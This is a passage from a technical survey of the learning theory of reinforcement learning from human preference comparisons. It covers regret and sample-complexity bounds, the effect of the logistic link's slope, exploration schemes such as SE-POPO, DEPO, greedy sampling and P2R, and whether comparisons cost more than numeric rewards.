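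The condition fails if $y$ is more than one unit better than $y'$, but making $y$ the new opponent then improves the opponent by more than one unit. After about $R_{\max}$ intervals, the sampler is usually within one unit of the best response, and the conversion applies.

### The seventh power

Theorem 4.5 in the 2025 paper gives the number of comparisons for an average reward shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$:

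$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

In each interval, the fraction of responses that fail to make the required progress is of order $R_{\max}\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal R|/T}$. Summing over $R_{\max}$ intervals multiplies this by $R_{\max}$, and each failure can lose up to $R_{\max}$ in reward, so the total loss is at most of order $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal R|/T}$. Keeping this loss below a fixed target requires $T$ to scale as $R_{\max}^6$. Since there are $R_{\max}$ intervals of length $T$, their total length scales as $R_{\max}^7$.

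The next table compares the seventh power with the link factors from the previous section, which are $\kappa^2$ for the plain squared-error analysis and $\kappa$ for the Hellinger analysis.

| Reward range | $R_{\max}^7$ | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78,125 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 10 million | 22,028 | 485 million |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 485 million | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |
| 30 | 22 billion | $1.1\times10^{13}$ | $1.1\times10^{26}$ |

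The seventh power stays above $\kappa$ until the range reaches about 21.5, where the better response loses only about one in two billion comparisons. These factors omit constants and multiply different dimensions, so they don't predict which algorithm would need fewer comparisons. But the polynomial bound isn't necessarily smaller at moderate ranges.

The theorem also bounds only the quality of the final policy, not the regret during the early intervals, when the learner may still be choosing poor responses.

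### What the number of features can contain

Theorem 4.5 has no $\kappa$, but it assumes that the preference probabilities themselves are linear in $d$ features. With linear rewards and a logistic link, the probabilities generally aren't linear in the same features. An appendix replaces $d$ with a generalized eluder coefficient of the preference class, but this coefficient can be exponentially large even when the rewards have few features.

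The earlier example with nearly perpendicular vectors, in which the best item has reward $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference policy returns the anchor except with probability $e^{-b}$. POPO's first interval then requires the exponentially long search described by Dong and colleagues. POPO's regret bound can hold here only if the coefficient is also exponential in $b$, up to polynomial factors, even though the example can be built with a number of reward features proportional to $b$.

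SE-POPO might still solve this problem quickly. If the first interval fails, its output, a mixture of mostly ordinary items, becomes the next sampler. Comparisons between ordinary items can reveal the best one, as they did for the code vectors. Theorem 4.5 can't establish this because its proof requires low preference regret in every interval.

The theorem places only a mild condition on the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the best policy to the reference must be moderate, and the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. If a question has one correct answer and the reference policy gives it with probability $q$, the divergence is $\log(1/q)$, so the bound depends logarithmically on how rare that answer is.

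### Experiments with different opponents

Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the judge instead of people. After three rounds of training, it won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts from the training distribution. XPO won 73.0%, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, won 72.4%. In this version both responses come from the current policy, so the experiment doesn't test the schedule of fixed samplers in the theorem.

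A second experiment, based on DPO, tests the choice of opponent more directly. When both responses came from the current policy, the final model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the starting model. The average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 and −2.63. The printed table appears to swap these averages, since the paper's text and main results fit the opposite assignment. The starting model is a weak opponent, so the win rates against it were close to their ceiling and hardly reflected the difference in reward.

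### Comparing successive policies

Comparing two responses with similar rewards isn't always useful. Li and Yan (2025) show this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. They study VPO, an optimistic method that draws both responses from the current policy. VPO's bonus measures rewards relative to a fixed policy that favors the best action.

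If the first comparison doesn't include the best action, the data leave open how much better the other two actions might be. VPO is optimistic, so it almost always chooses those two, and comparing them with each other reveals nothing about the best action. With probability at least 16%, the policy's value stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner's model allows. For $r_{\max}/\beta = 10$, this is about 11,000 rounds. A flat link doesn't cause this exponential delay, because the true rewards differ by at most 1 and the link's slope at those differences is at least 0.197.

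In the second example, the difficulty comes from the Bradley–Terry link. The three actions have rewards 0, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$, and the reference policy almost always chooses the first. If every comparison includes a response from the reference policy, both good actions win almost every time, and the learner can't tell which is better. With probability at least 1/64, its policy then remains suboptimal for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with $r_{\max}$. Comparing the two good actions directly would quickly reveal the better one, which wins 88% of the time.

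Li and Yan's algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, much as Wu and Sun do. It also measures its optimistic bonus relative to the current policy, so the comparisons concern the differences about which it is being optimistic. For $A$ actions, no prompts and no KL penalty, they prove regret of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}r_{\max}^{3/2} + A^2r_{\max}\big)\sqrt T,$$

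up to logarithms. The factor $\kappa$ disappears without a coverage condition, and the number of comparisons grows at most like $r_{\max}^3$ for fixed $A$. But in language generation, an action is a whole response, and the number of possible responses is itself exponential in their length.

With a KL penalty, the bound also depends on how well the reference policy agrees with people. Suppose that whenever one action's reward exceeds another's by at least $\log\tau$, the reference policy makes the better action at least $1/M$ times as likely as the worse one. (Li and Yan write $\kappa$ for $M$, which has nothing to do with the link's slope.) The regret is then at most

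$$\big(\tau + M^\beta\, T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)$$

times a polynomial in $A$, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$.

Either constant can reintroduce an exponential. If $\tau$ is slightly above $e^{r_{\max}}$, no pair meets the condition, so $M = 1$ and the exponential appears only in an additive term that doesn't grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. If $\tau = 1$, a poor reference policy makes $M$ large, but a small $\beta$ keeps $M^\beta$ small. With $M = 22{,}000$, setting $\beta = 0.02$ gives $M^\beta = 1.22$ and regret that grows like $T^{0.505}$, while $\beta = 1$ gives $M^\beta = 22{,}000$ and regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$. Li and Yan conjecture that, with a KL penalty, removing exponential factors must make regret grow faster than $\sqrt T$.

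### A bonus based on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to choose better comparisons with DEPO, an algorithm that adds a larger bonus for pairs whose feature differences point in directions that past comparisons rarely covered. DEPO assumes linear rewards with $d$ features, feature differences $\psi$ of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most $S$, so the reward range is $S$.

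This doesn't remove the exponential. The width of the confidence set is proportional to the reciprocal of the smallest slope, and the theorem bounds preference regret by order

$$\sqrt T\log|\mathcal R| + e^{O(S)}\,d\sqrt T .$$

The exponential is in the leading term, even though the regret is measured in preference probabilities.

A second version assumes that comparisons cover every direction in feature space. In each round, given the past, the expected value of $\psi\psi^\top$ must be at least $\gamma$ times the identity matrix. The exploration term then becomes

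$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\,\Big(\sqrt{T/\gamma} + 1/\gamma^2\Big).$$

This can't improve the order of the bound, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement when coverage is good. Since $\psi$ has length at most 1, the trace of the expected matrix is at most 1. A matrix that is at least $\gamma$ times the identity has trace at least $d\gamma$, so $\gamma \le 1/d$. The first part of the new term is therefore at least $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$, the same order as before. Good coverage also conflicts with comparing only similar responses, because the feature differences between them may all be small.

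The practical version of DEPO replaces the theoretical confidence width with a scale estimated from past comparisons, so the exponential factor doesn't enter the computation. In experiments with the same base model and reward model as SE-POPO, it won 74.1% of held-out comparisons, while SE-POPO won 73.2%, each with a reported margin of about half a percentage point. These results give some support to the choice of comparisons but don't test the theorem's dependence on $S$.

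### When regularization does the exploring

With a strong enough KL penalty, a learner can do without an exploration bonus. Suppose it maximizes expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. For a reward function $R$, the best policy then chooses response $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)} .$$

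*Greedy sampling* estimates the reward function and chooses a policy as if the estimate were correct. In each comparison, it draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* bounds the regret by an eluder dimension times $\log T$ and a factor exponential in $\eta$. The statement for Bradley–Terry preferences gives this factor as $e^\eta$, but *When Greedy Sampling Explores* follows the 2025 proof and finds $\eta e^{2\eta}$. The September 2026 paper then removes the eluder dimension, with regret of order

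$$\eta e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|T}{\delta}.$$

The argument is simplest with numeric rewards:

1. The regret in round $t$ is at most $\eta$ times an expected squared error of the reward estimate. Because the KL penalty makes the objective curved around its maximum, a small error in the policy has only a second-order cost.
2. That expectation is over a policy of the exponential form above. Any two such policies give the same response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, so data from all the earlier policies are relevant to it.
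3. The total squared error over the past is at most logarithmic, so the expected error in round $t$ is of order $e^{2\eta}/t$, up to a logarithm. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives another factor of $\log T$.

This is consistent with the eluder dimension of $N-1$ for the class with one special item among $N$, because the KL penalty can make the search unnecessary. With a million items, a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 1$, even the best policy chooses the special item less than three times in a million, and a learner that never searches loses less than one millionth of a reward unit per round. For the best policy to choose the special item half the time, $\eta$ must be about 13.8. The factor $e^{2\eta}$ is then $10^{12}$, so the difficulty of the search appears in the dependence on $\eta$ instead of the eluder dimension.

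Both papers assume a finite class that contains the truth, and a reference policy that can produce every response under consideration. Neither assumes a minimum probability for each response, because the best policy raises any response's probability under the reference policy by a factor of at most $e^\eta$. The 2025 paper uses the same fact for learning from a fixed dataset. If the dataset's responses follow the reference policy, then on the order of $\eta e^{2\eta}\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. For other datasets, the bound also includes a coverage coefficient, which is large if the data rarely include pairs that the reference policy would produce.

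### Restoring the reward range

For Bradley–Terry rewards with range $B$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the rescaling described earlier gives $\eta = B/\beta$, so the greedy factor $e^{2\eta}$ becomes $e^{2B/\beta}$. The link now contributes a factor of $\kappa$ or $\kappa^2$, depending on the proof, instead of a small constant. For $B=5$ and $\beta=1$, the product $\kappa e^{2B/\beta}$ is about 3.3 million.

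Penalties used in practice can be much weaker. Li and Yan report that the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. Even with a reward range of 1, $\beta = 0.02$ gives $\eta = 50$ and $e^{2\eta} \approx 10^{43}$, which makes the greedy bound too large to be useful.

For general preferences, the learner can avoid $\kappa$ by measuring success in win probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. It looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete, each with a KL penalty. The September 2026 paper proves regret of order $\eta e^{3\eta}\log T\log(|\mathcal P|T/\delta)$ for this objective. The bound does not depend on a reward range, and it also covers Bradley–Terry preferences with a large reward range. The drawback is that the objective rates a response that wins 99.99% of its comparisons only slightly above one that wins 99%.

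The exponential in $\eta$ is also avoidable if the learner explores explicitly. For Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1, adding an uncertainty bonus gives regret of order

$$\min\big\{\eta\, d_{\text{BT}},\; \sqrt{d_{\text{BT}}\,T}\big\},$$

up to logarithms, where $d_{\text{BT}}$ is the eluder dimension of the reward differences. With $d_{\text{BT}} = 1{,}000$ and $T=10{,}000$, the greedy bound is smaller only for $\eta$ below about 2.3. In a small simulation with numeric rewards, greedy sampling had lower regret for small and moderate $\eta$, and the bonus was better for large $\eta$.

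The next table shows what each guarantee assumes and where an exponential can remain.

| Method | Rewards | Reference policy and penalty | Effect of the link | Possible exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO | range $R_{\max}$, probabilities linear in $d$ features | moderate divergence, vanishing penalty | $R_{\max}^7$ replaces $\kappa$ | $d$, if only the rewards are linear |
| Li and Yan, no penalty | range $r_{\max}$, $A$ actions, no prompts | no condition | $\kappa$ disappears | $A$, for text |
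| Li and Yan, with penalty | same | agreement measured by $\tau$ and $M$ | $\kappa$ disappears | $\tau$ or $M^\beta$, and $A$ for text |
| DEPO | linear, range $S$ | no limit on the penalty, optional coverage condition | $e^{O(S)}$ in the leading term | the same factor |
| Greedy, Bradley–Terry | between 0 and 1 | every response possible, fixed penalty | constant only because of the range | $e^{2\eta}$ |
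| Greedy, general preferences | none needed | same | $\kappa$ doesn't arise | $e^{3\eta}$ |
| Bonus, Bradley–Terry | between 0 and 1 | same | constant only because of the range | $d_{\text{BT}}$, for some nonlinear classes |

All of these guarantees concern single decisions, while Wang and colleagues' conjecture concerns trajectories with unknown transitions. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues list multi-step problems among the open questions.

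## Whether comparisons cost more than numeric rewards

Researchers disagree about whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from numeric rewards. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) calls preference-based reinforcement learning "much harder to solve" than the reward-based kind, because the rewards stay hidden and the usual algorithms need them to compute values. Three years later, Wang and colleagues argued that these same algorithms can learn from preferences with little or no added difficulty. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Replacing numbers with comparisons could require more episodes in the environment, more answers from people, or exploration of a harder function class, and a learner may face one of these requirements without the others.

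### Interaction with the environment

P2R, the method of Wang and colleagues, is an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a person. The algorithm requests a reward for each trajectory it produces, and P2R returns a number. At the start, P2R runs a random policy once to get an anchor trajectory $\tau_0$, and its confidence set is the whole reward class. When the algorithm submits a trajectory $\tau$, P2R proceeds as follows:

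1. If it has labeled $\tau$ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise, it checks how much the remaining candidates disagree about $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If their values all lie within $2\epsilon_0$ of each other, it returns one of them without asking the person.
3. If they disagree by more, it asks for $m$ comparisons of $\tau$ with $\tau_0$. The label is the reward difference at which the link gives the observed share of wins for $\tau$.
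4. It then discards every candidate whose summed squared error on the labels from comparisons exceeds $\epsilon_0^2/4$.

All labels are relative to the anchor, which shifts the value of every policy equally and so doesn't affect which policy is best.

Theorem 4 applies to any algorithm that still finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best when each reward label is wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. With $\epsilon_0 = g(\varepsilon)/2$, P2R's labels are accurate enough. The algorithm then needs the same number of episodes as it would with such labels from any other source, plus one for the anchor. The number of comparisons is of order

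$$\frac{\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal R}, \epsilon_0)^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

up to logarithms. One factor of the dimension limits how many different trajectories P2R has to ask about, since each of them extends an eluder sequence. The other comes from the precision of the labels. If $d$ is the dimension, the errors of up to $d$ labels add up in the confidence set, so each label must be accurate to $\epsilon_0/(4\sqrt d)$. This takes on the order of $d/(\alpha^2\epsilon_0^2)$ comparisons per trajectory.

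Extra comparisons need no extra episodes because people can judge the same two trajectories many times. But repeated comparisons of the same trajectories add no information about the transitions, so they can't replace episodes. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, several sources compare each pair of trajectories, but this doesn't reduce the regret from learning the transitions.

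Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to problems with finitely many states and actions. Suppose there are $|\mathcal S| = 10$ states, $|\mathcal A| = 5$ actions and $H = 10$ steps per episode, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the person compares single steps. With numeric rewards, an existing algorithm, UCBVI-BF, needs on the order of $H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If each step's label is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(4H)$, the value of any policy changes by at most $\varepsilon/4$. A policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best under these labels is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the true rewards, so $g(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon/(4H)$. Aiming for $\varepsilon/2$ instead of $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many episodes, but order notation omits this constant factor.

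The dimension is of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| = 50$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 1$, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Order | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | $H^3\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 50,000 |
| Comparisons, Theorem 4 | $H^2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 6.5 million |
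| Comparisons, each state and action labeled separately | $H^2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 129,000 |
| Numeric ratings with noise of variance 1 | $H^2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000 |

The third row is smaller because, in a finite problem, P2R never has to predict one label from another and doesn't need the extra precision. Even so, it has 26 times as many comparisons as the last row has ratings. An analysis that accounts for the variance of the answers would reduce this factor to about 5.

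Wang and colleagues say that the number of comparisons does not scale with the number of episodes the algorithm needs, but this depends on $g$, the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. They also show how to make any algorithm tolerate small errors, by randomly replacing each reward with $2H$ or $-2H$, with probabilities that keep the average correct. A small error in the reward barely changes these probabilities, so over $C$ episodes the algorithm's chance of failure at most triples if the errors are below $1/C$. But with $g = 1/C$, the number of comparisons grows like $C^2$, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 episodes, before the other factors are included.

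### Human labels

A comparison loses more of the information in numeric ratings when the two options' rewards are further apart. Suppose a person rates each option by its reward plus independent standard Gumbel noise and picks the option with the higher rating. These choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a comparison reveals only the sign of the difference between the two noisy ratings. The difference itself carries Fisher information 1/3 about the reward difference $z$, while its sign carries $\sigma'(z)$. The sign therefore retains 75% of the information when the rewards are equal, 59% at a reward difference of 1, 2% at 5, and 0.014% at 10.

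In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues derive the lower bound mentioned earlier by building comparisons from yes-or-no labels on single trajectories. Any problem that is hard with these labels is therefore also hard with the comparisons. If the transitions have $d_{\text{tr}}$ features and the preference probabilities are linear in $d_{\text{pref}}$ features, every algorithm has regret of at least order

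$$(d_{\text{tr}} + d_{\text{pref}})\sqrt K$$

on some problem. PbOP's upper bound is $d_{\text{tr}}\sqrt{HK} + d_{\text{pref}}\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, so the two differ only by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the transition term. Chen and colleagues also adapt PbOP to yes-or-no labels and prove almost the same bound. In this linear setting, comparing two trajectories costs about as much as labeling each one.

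A learner can save labels by asking for a comparison only when it is unsure which action is best. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proposes AURORA, an algorithm for choosing actions in different contexts. AURORA keeps every preference function that is close enough to its past predictions and finds the best action under each one. If the best action is the same under all of them, AURORA plays it without asking. Otherwise, it asks for a comparison between two of these actions. At first it picks the two uniformly at random, but once its accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold of order $\sqrt T$, it favors actions that it predicts to be good.

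The regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$\min\{\sqrt T,\; d/\Delta\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\{T,\; d^2/\Delta^2\},$$

leaving out factors such as the number of actions. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension of the preference functions before the link, and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats another in any context. With $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the second formula gives 10,000 questions, whether there are a million rounds or a billion. With $\Delta = 0.001$ and a million rounds, it allows a question in every round.

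Sekhari and colleagues describe their regret bound as comparable to the regret a learner can achieve with numeric rewards. They assume that reward differences lie between −1 and 1, so $\kappa$ is at most 5.1 for the logistic link. AURORA's threshold for keeping functions contains $1/\alpha^2$, which would rise from 26 to about 22,600 if reward differences could lie anywhere between −5 and 5.

Imitation learning can also use comparisons. An expert compares two actions by the reward it would expect to collect after each one under its own policy, and the learner can become better than the expert. Earlier methods with this guarantee needed to see both the expert's actions and the rewards.

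Asking for a ranking is another way to get more from each request. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a ranking of $K$ trajectories contains $\lfloor K/2 \rfloor$ independent comparisons. P2R then needs fewer requests by a factor of about $K$, as long as $K$ is not too large. But P2R needs repeated comparisons of the same two trajectories, so the person would have to rank many copies of each as if they were unrelated, which Wang and colleagues consider improbable. The same doubt applies to P2R without rankings, because a person who has already compared two recordings will probably repeat the earlier answer. In the finite example, even the third row of the table requires about 2,600 independent answers about each state and action.

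### The function class

Ben Yahmed and colleagues claim that, for general reward classes, learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. Their algorithm, GINOP, is the one that scores each pair by its estimated rewards plus an uncertainty bonus, here written $\omega_t$. Let $(x_t, x_t')$ be the pair it chooses and $x^*$ the best option. Since GINOP preferred its own pair to $(x^*, x_t)$ and $(x^*, x_t')$, the shortfalls of $x_t$ and $x_t'$ are at most

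$$\hat f(x_t') - \hat f(x_t) + \omega_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat f(x_t) - \hat f(x_t') + \omega_t,$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated reward function. The estimates cancel when we add these bounds, so the average regret of the pair is at most $\omega_t(x_t,x_t')$.

To keep $\kappa$ out of the main term, they define a *locally sensitive eluder dimension*. A new pair $z$ extends the sequence if some candidate $q$ has a total expected excess log-loss of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on the earlier pairs and yet

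$$\sigma'(q^*(z))\,\big(q^*(z)-q(z)\big)^2 > \varepsilon^2,$$

where $q^*$ gives the true reward differences. The slope in this condition reduces the weight of errors about comparisons with an almost certain outcome. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the regret is of order

$$2d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$$

up to logarithms. The first term has the same order as Russo and Van Roy's bound for numeric rewards. For $d=10$, however, the second term is larger until about 57 million rounds at a reward range of 5, and until 1.2 trillion at a range of 10. Preferences therefore match numeric rewards in the long run, but the bound allows a very long wait.

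For nonlinear classes, the claim can fail even when $\kappa$ is small, because the theorem uses the dimension of the difference class. In the earlier class, without item 0, $r_j$ gives item $j$ a reward of $3j+1$ and every other item $3j$, so the reward range is 1. If ratings have noise of variance 1, the average of ten ratings of item 1 identifies $j$ with an error probability below 0.1%, whatever the number of items. With comparisons, both answers are equally likely until item $j$ appears. Each comparison shows only two items, so finding item $j$ takes about $N/4$ comparisons on average, or 250 for 1,000 items. The advantage of ratings would disappear if their noise were as large as the spread of the levels $3j$.

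Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, extend the theory to trajectories with a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which accounts for both long trajectories and comparative feedback. In linear Markov decision processes (MDPs), where rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, this dimension is of order $dH$. They prove a regret bound of order

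$$dH\sqrt T\,\max\big(H^{3/2},\, 1/\kappa\big)$$

up to logarithms. They describe $\kappa$ only as "a problem-dependent constant". Since the bound gets worse as their $\kappa$ shrinks, it is probably the smallest slope, which this report calls $\alpha$.

If so, the second term in the maximum, which depends on the link, matters a lot. With a logistic link and trajectory rewards between 0 and $H$, it is larger than the first term, $H^{3/2}$, for every $H$. For $H=5$ it is 150, compared with 11, and for $H=10$ it is 22,028, compared with 32. The first term can be larger only if trajectory rewards stay closer together. With a reward range of 1, for example, it is larger from $H=3$ onwards. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numeric rewards. Their bound supports this for the dependence on $T$ and $d$, but not on the reward range.

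For smooth rewards and transitions that aren't linear in a few features, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, with one comparison per episode. Their algorithm, PROSTO, estimates rewards by logistic regression and adds random noise to explore. The class is a Matérn kernel class, with a smoothness parameter $\nu$ and $d$ input coordinates. Writing $b = 1 + 2\nu/d$, their bound for large $K$ is of order

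$$\kappa H^{5/2} K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},$$

where $\kappa$ is again the largest reciprocal slope over differences from $-H$ to $H$.

For $\nu=2.5$, this bound grows like $K^{0.70}$ with one input coordinate and like $K^{0.92}$ with five. Halving the guaranteed average regret would take about 10 times as many episodes with one coordinate and about 4,000 times as many with five. Preference feedback isn't the only reason for these slow rates. Pavlovic and colleagues note that even with a numeric reward at every step, the first guarantee of this kind for all Matérn kernels dates from 2024 and comes from a method with no known efficient implementation. PROSTO, by contrast, runs in polynomial time.

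### Judging a whole trajectory once

Much of the difficulty attributed to preferences comes from giving one judgment for a whole trajectory. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a comparison loses both the size of the reward difference and which steps earned the reward. A single numeric score for the whole trajectory would lose only the information about steps. To measure the difficulty that comparisons add, we therefore have to use such scores as the baseline, rather than a reward at every step.

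An example shows how much harder learning can be when the learner gets only one judgment per episode. A secret sequence specifies the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps. A right choice earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. At the end, a final reward cancels all the points and adds 1 only if all 20 choices were right. A learner that sees every reward knows the secret after one episode. But the total reward is 1 for the secret sequence and 0 for the other million or so, so a learner that sees only totals needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find it. Learning from comparisons of totals is also hard, even though the reward range is only 1 and $\kappa$ is 5.1, because the exponential search is already necessary when the learner sees the totals themselves.

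*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem of assigning credit to actions when rewards appear only at the end of a trajectory, and gives a sample-efficient algorithm for general function classes. Some of the obstacles in the kernel setting have the same cause. The best known methods divide the state space into regions, but with random transitions the learner can't know in advance which regions a trajectory will visit. Standard exploration bonuses for trajectories also require knowing the trajectory before the episode begins. Both obstacles would remain if the person gave a numeric score instead of a comparison.

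This also limits what Theorem 4 implies about interaction. If the person compares single steps, P2R can supply rewards to a standard algorithm. If the person compares whole trajectories, the underlying algorithm must be able to learn from one reward per trajectory. In that case, "no extra episodes" means no more episodes than that algorithm needs, which can be far more than one that receives a reward at every step needs.

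### What the positive results assume

P2R requires that the reward class contain the true reward function, that the link function be known, and that the link's slope have a positive lower bound. Algorithms that learn from numeric rewards often make the first assumption too. The other two are specific to comparisons, and without them, knowing the preference probabilities exactly may not be enough to identify the best policy.

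A slightly wrong link causes errors that more comparisons can't fix. For example, P2R might assume a logistic link when the person's choices follow a probit link with the same slope at zero.

| True reward difference | P2R's label with unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 7.05 |

The finite example allows an error of 0.025 per step, so an error of 0.018 at a difference of 1 is acceptable. For comparisons of whole trajectories with larger differences, the error would probably be too large.

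Learners can avoid these assumptions by aiming for the von Neumann winner. If preferences depend only on the final states, Wang and colleagues run two copies of an algorithm for environments whose rewards may change adversarially. After each comparison, the winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. If each copy's regret is at most $c\sqrt K$, then $16c^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate winner. The count doesn't contain $\kappa$ because this method measures success in win probabilities. But this winner may not have the highest reward when outcomes are random.

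### Lower bounds with and without kappa

Some lower bounds on regret don't depend on $\kappa$, while others grow exponentially with the reward range. The last row describes a new example, explained below.

| Problem | Lower bound | Effect of a flat link |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2022), linear preference probabilities | regret of order $(d_{\text{tr}}+d_{\text{pref}})\sqrt K$ | none, because the link is straight |
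| Linear rewards under Bradley–Terry, any pair allowed | regret of order $d\sqrt T$ | none |
| Logistic bandits, regret in probabilities | regret of order $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ | only the slope at the best action |
| Estimating one reward difference at the edge of the range to within $\Delta$ | order $\kappa/\Delta^2$ comparisons | the full factor $\kappa$ |
| Search among $N$ items, comparisons with an anchor only | regret of at least $t/4$ up to round $N/2-1$ | $N$ can be exponential in the range |
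| Eluder dimension of logistic classes | exponential in the parameter length, in enough dimensions | exponential, but not a bound on regret |
| Random outcomes with rewards far apart | comparisons exponential in the gap | exponential for any choice of pairs |

The bound in the second row is from a 2024 paper that Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite. They explain that $\kappa_*$ is in the denominator in the third row only because regret there is a loss in success probability. When regret is measured in reward units, it increases with $\kappa_*$. The choice of units makes little difference for comparisons, since $\kappa_*$ is about 4.

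The last row modifies the three-state example of Wang and colleagues so that the link has a positive slope. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, and action $b$ leads to $s_2$. The learner knows that the rewards of $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 0 and −10, but not whether the reward of $s_1$ is 11 or 9. On average, $a$ therefore earns either 0.5 more or 0.5 less than $b$. Ten numeric ratings of $s_1$ with noise of variance 1 would identify the better action with an error probability below 0.1%.

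With a logistic link, the person prefers $s_2$ to $s_1$ with probability 0.0017% if the reward of $s_1$ is 11, and 0.012% if it is 9. After 5,000 comparisons, the chance that the person has never preferred $s_2$ is 92% in the first case and 54% in the second. Comparing $s_1$ with $s_3$ gives even less information, and no available state has a reward close to that of $s_1$. A learner that minimizes reward regret therefore needs thousands of comparisons here, and the number grows exponentially with the gap between the outcomes. The local slope that Wang and colleagues hoped could replace $\alpha$ would also be exponentially small.
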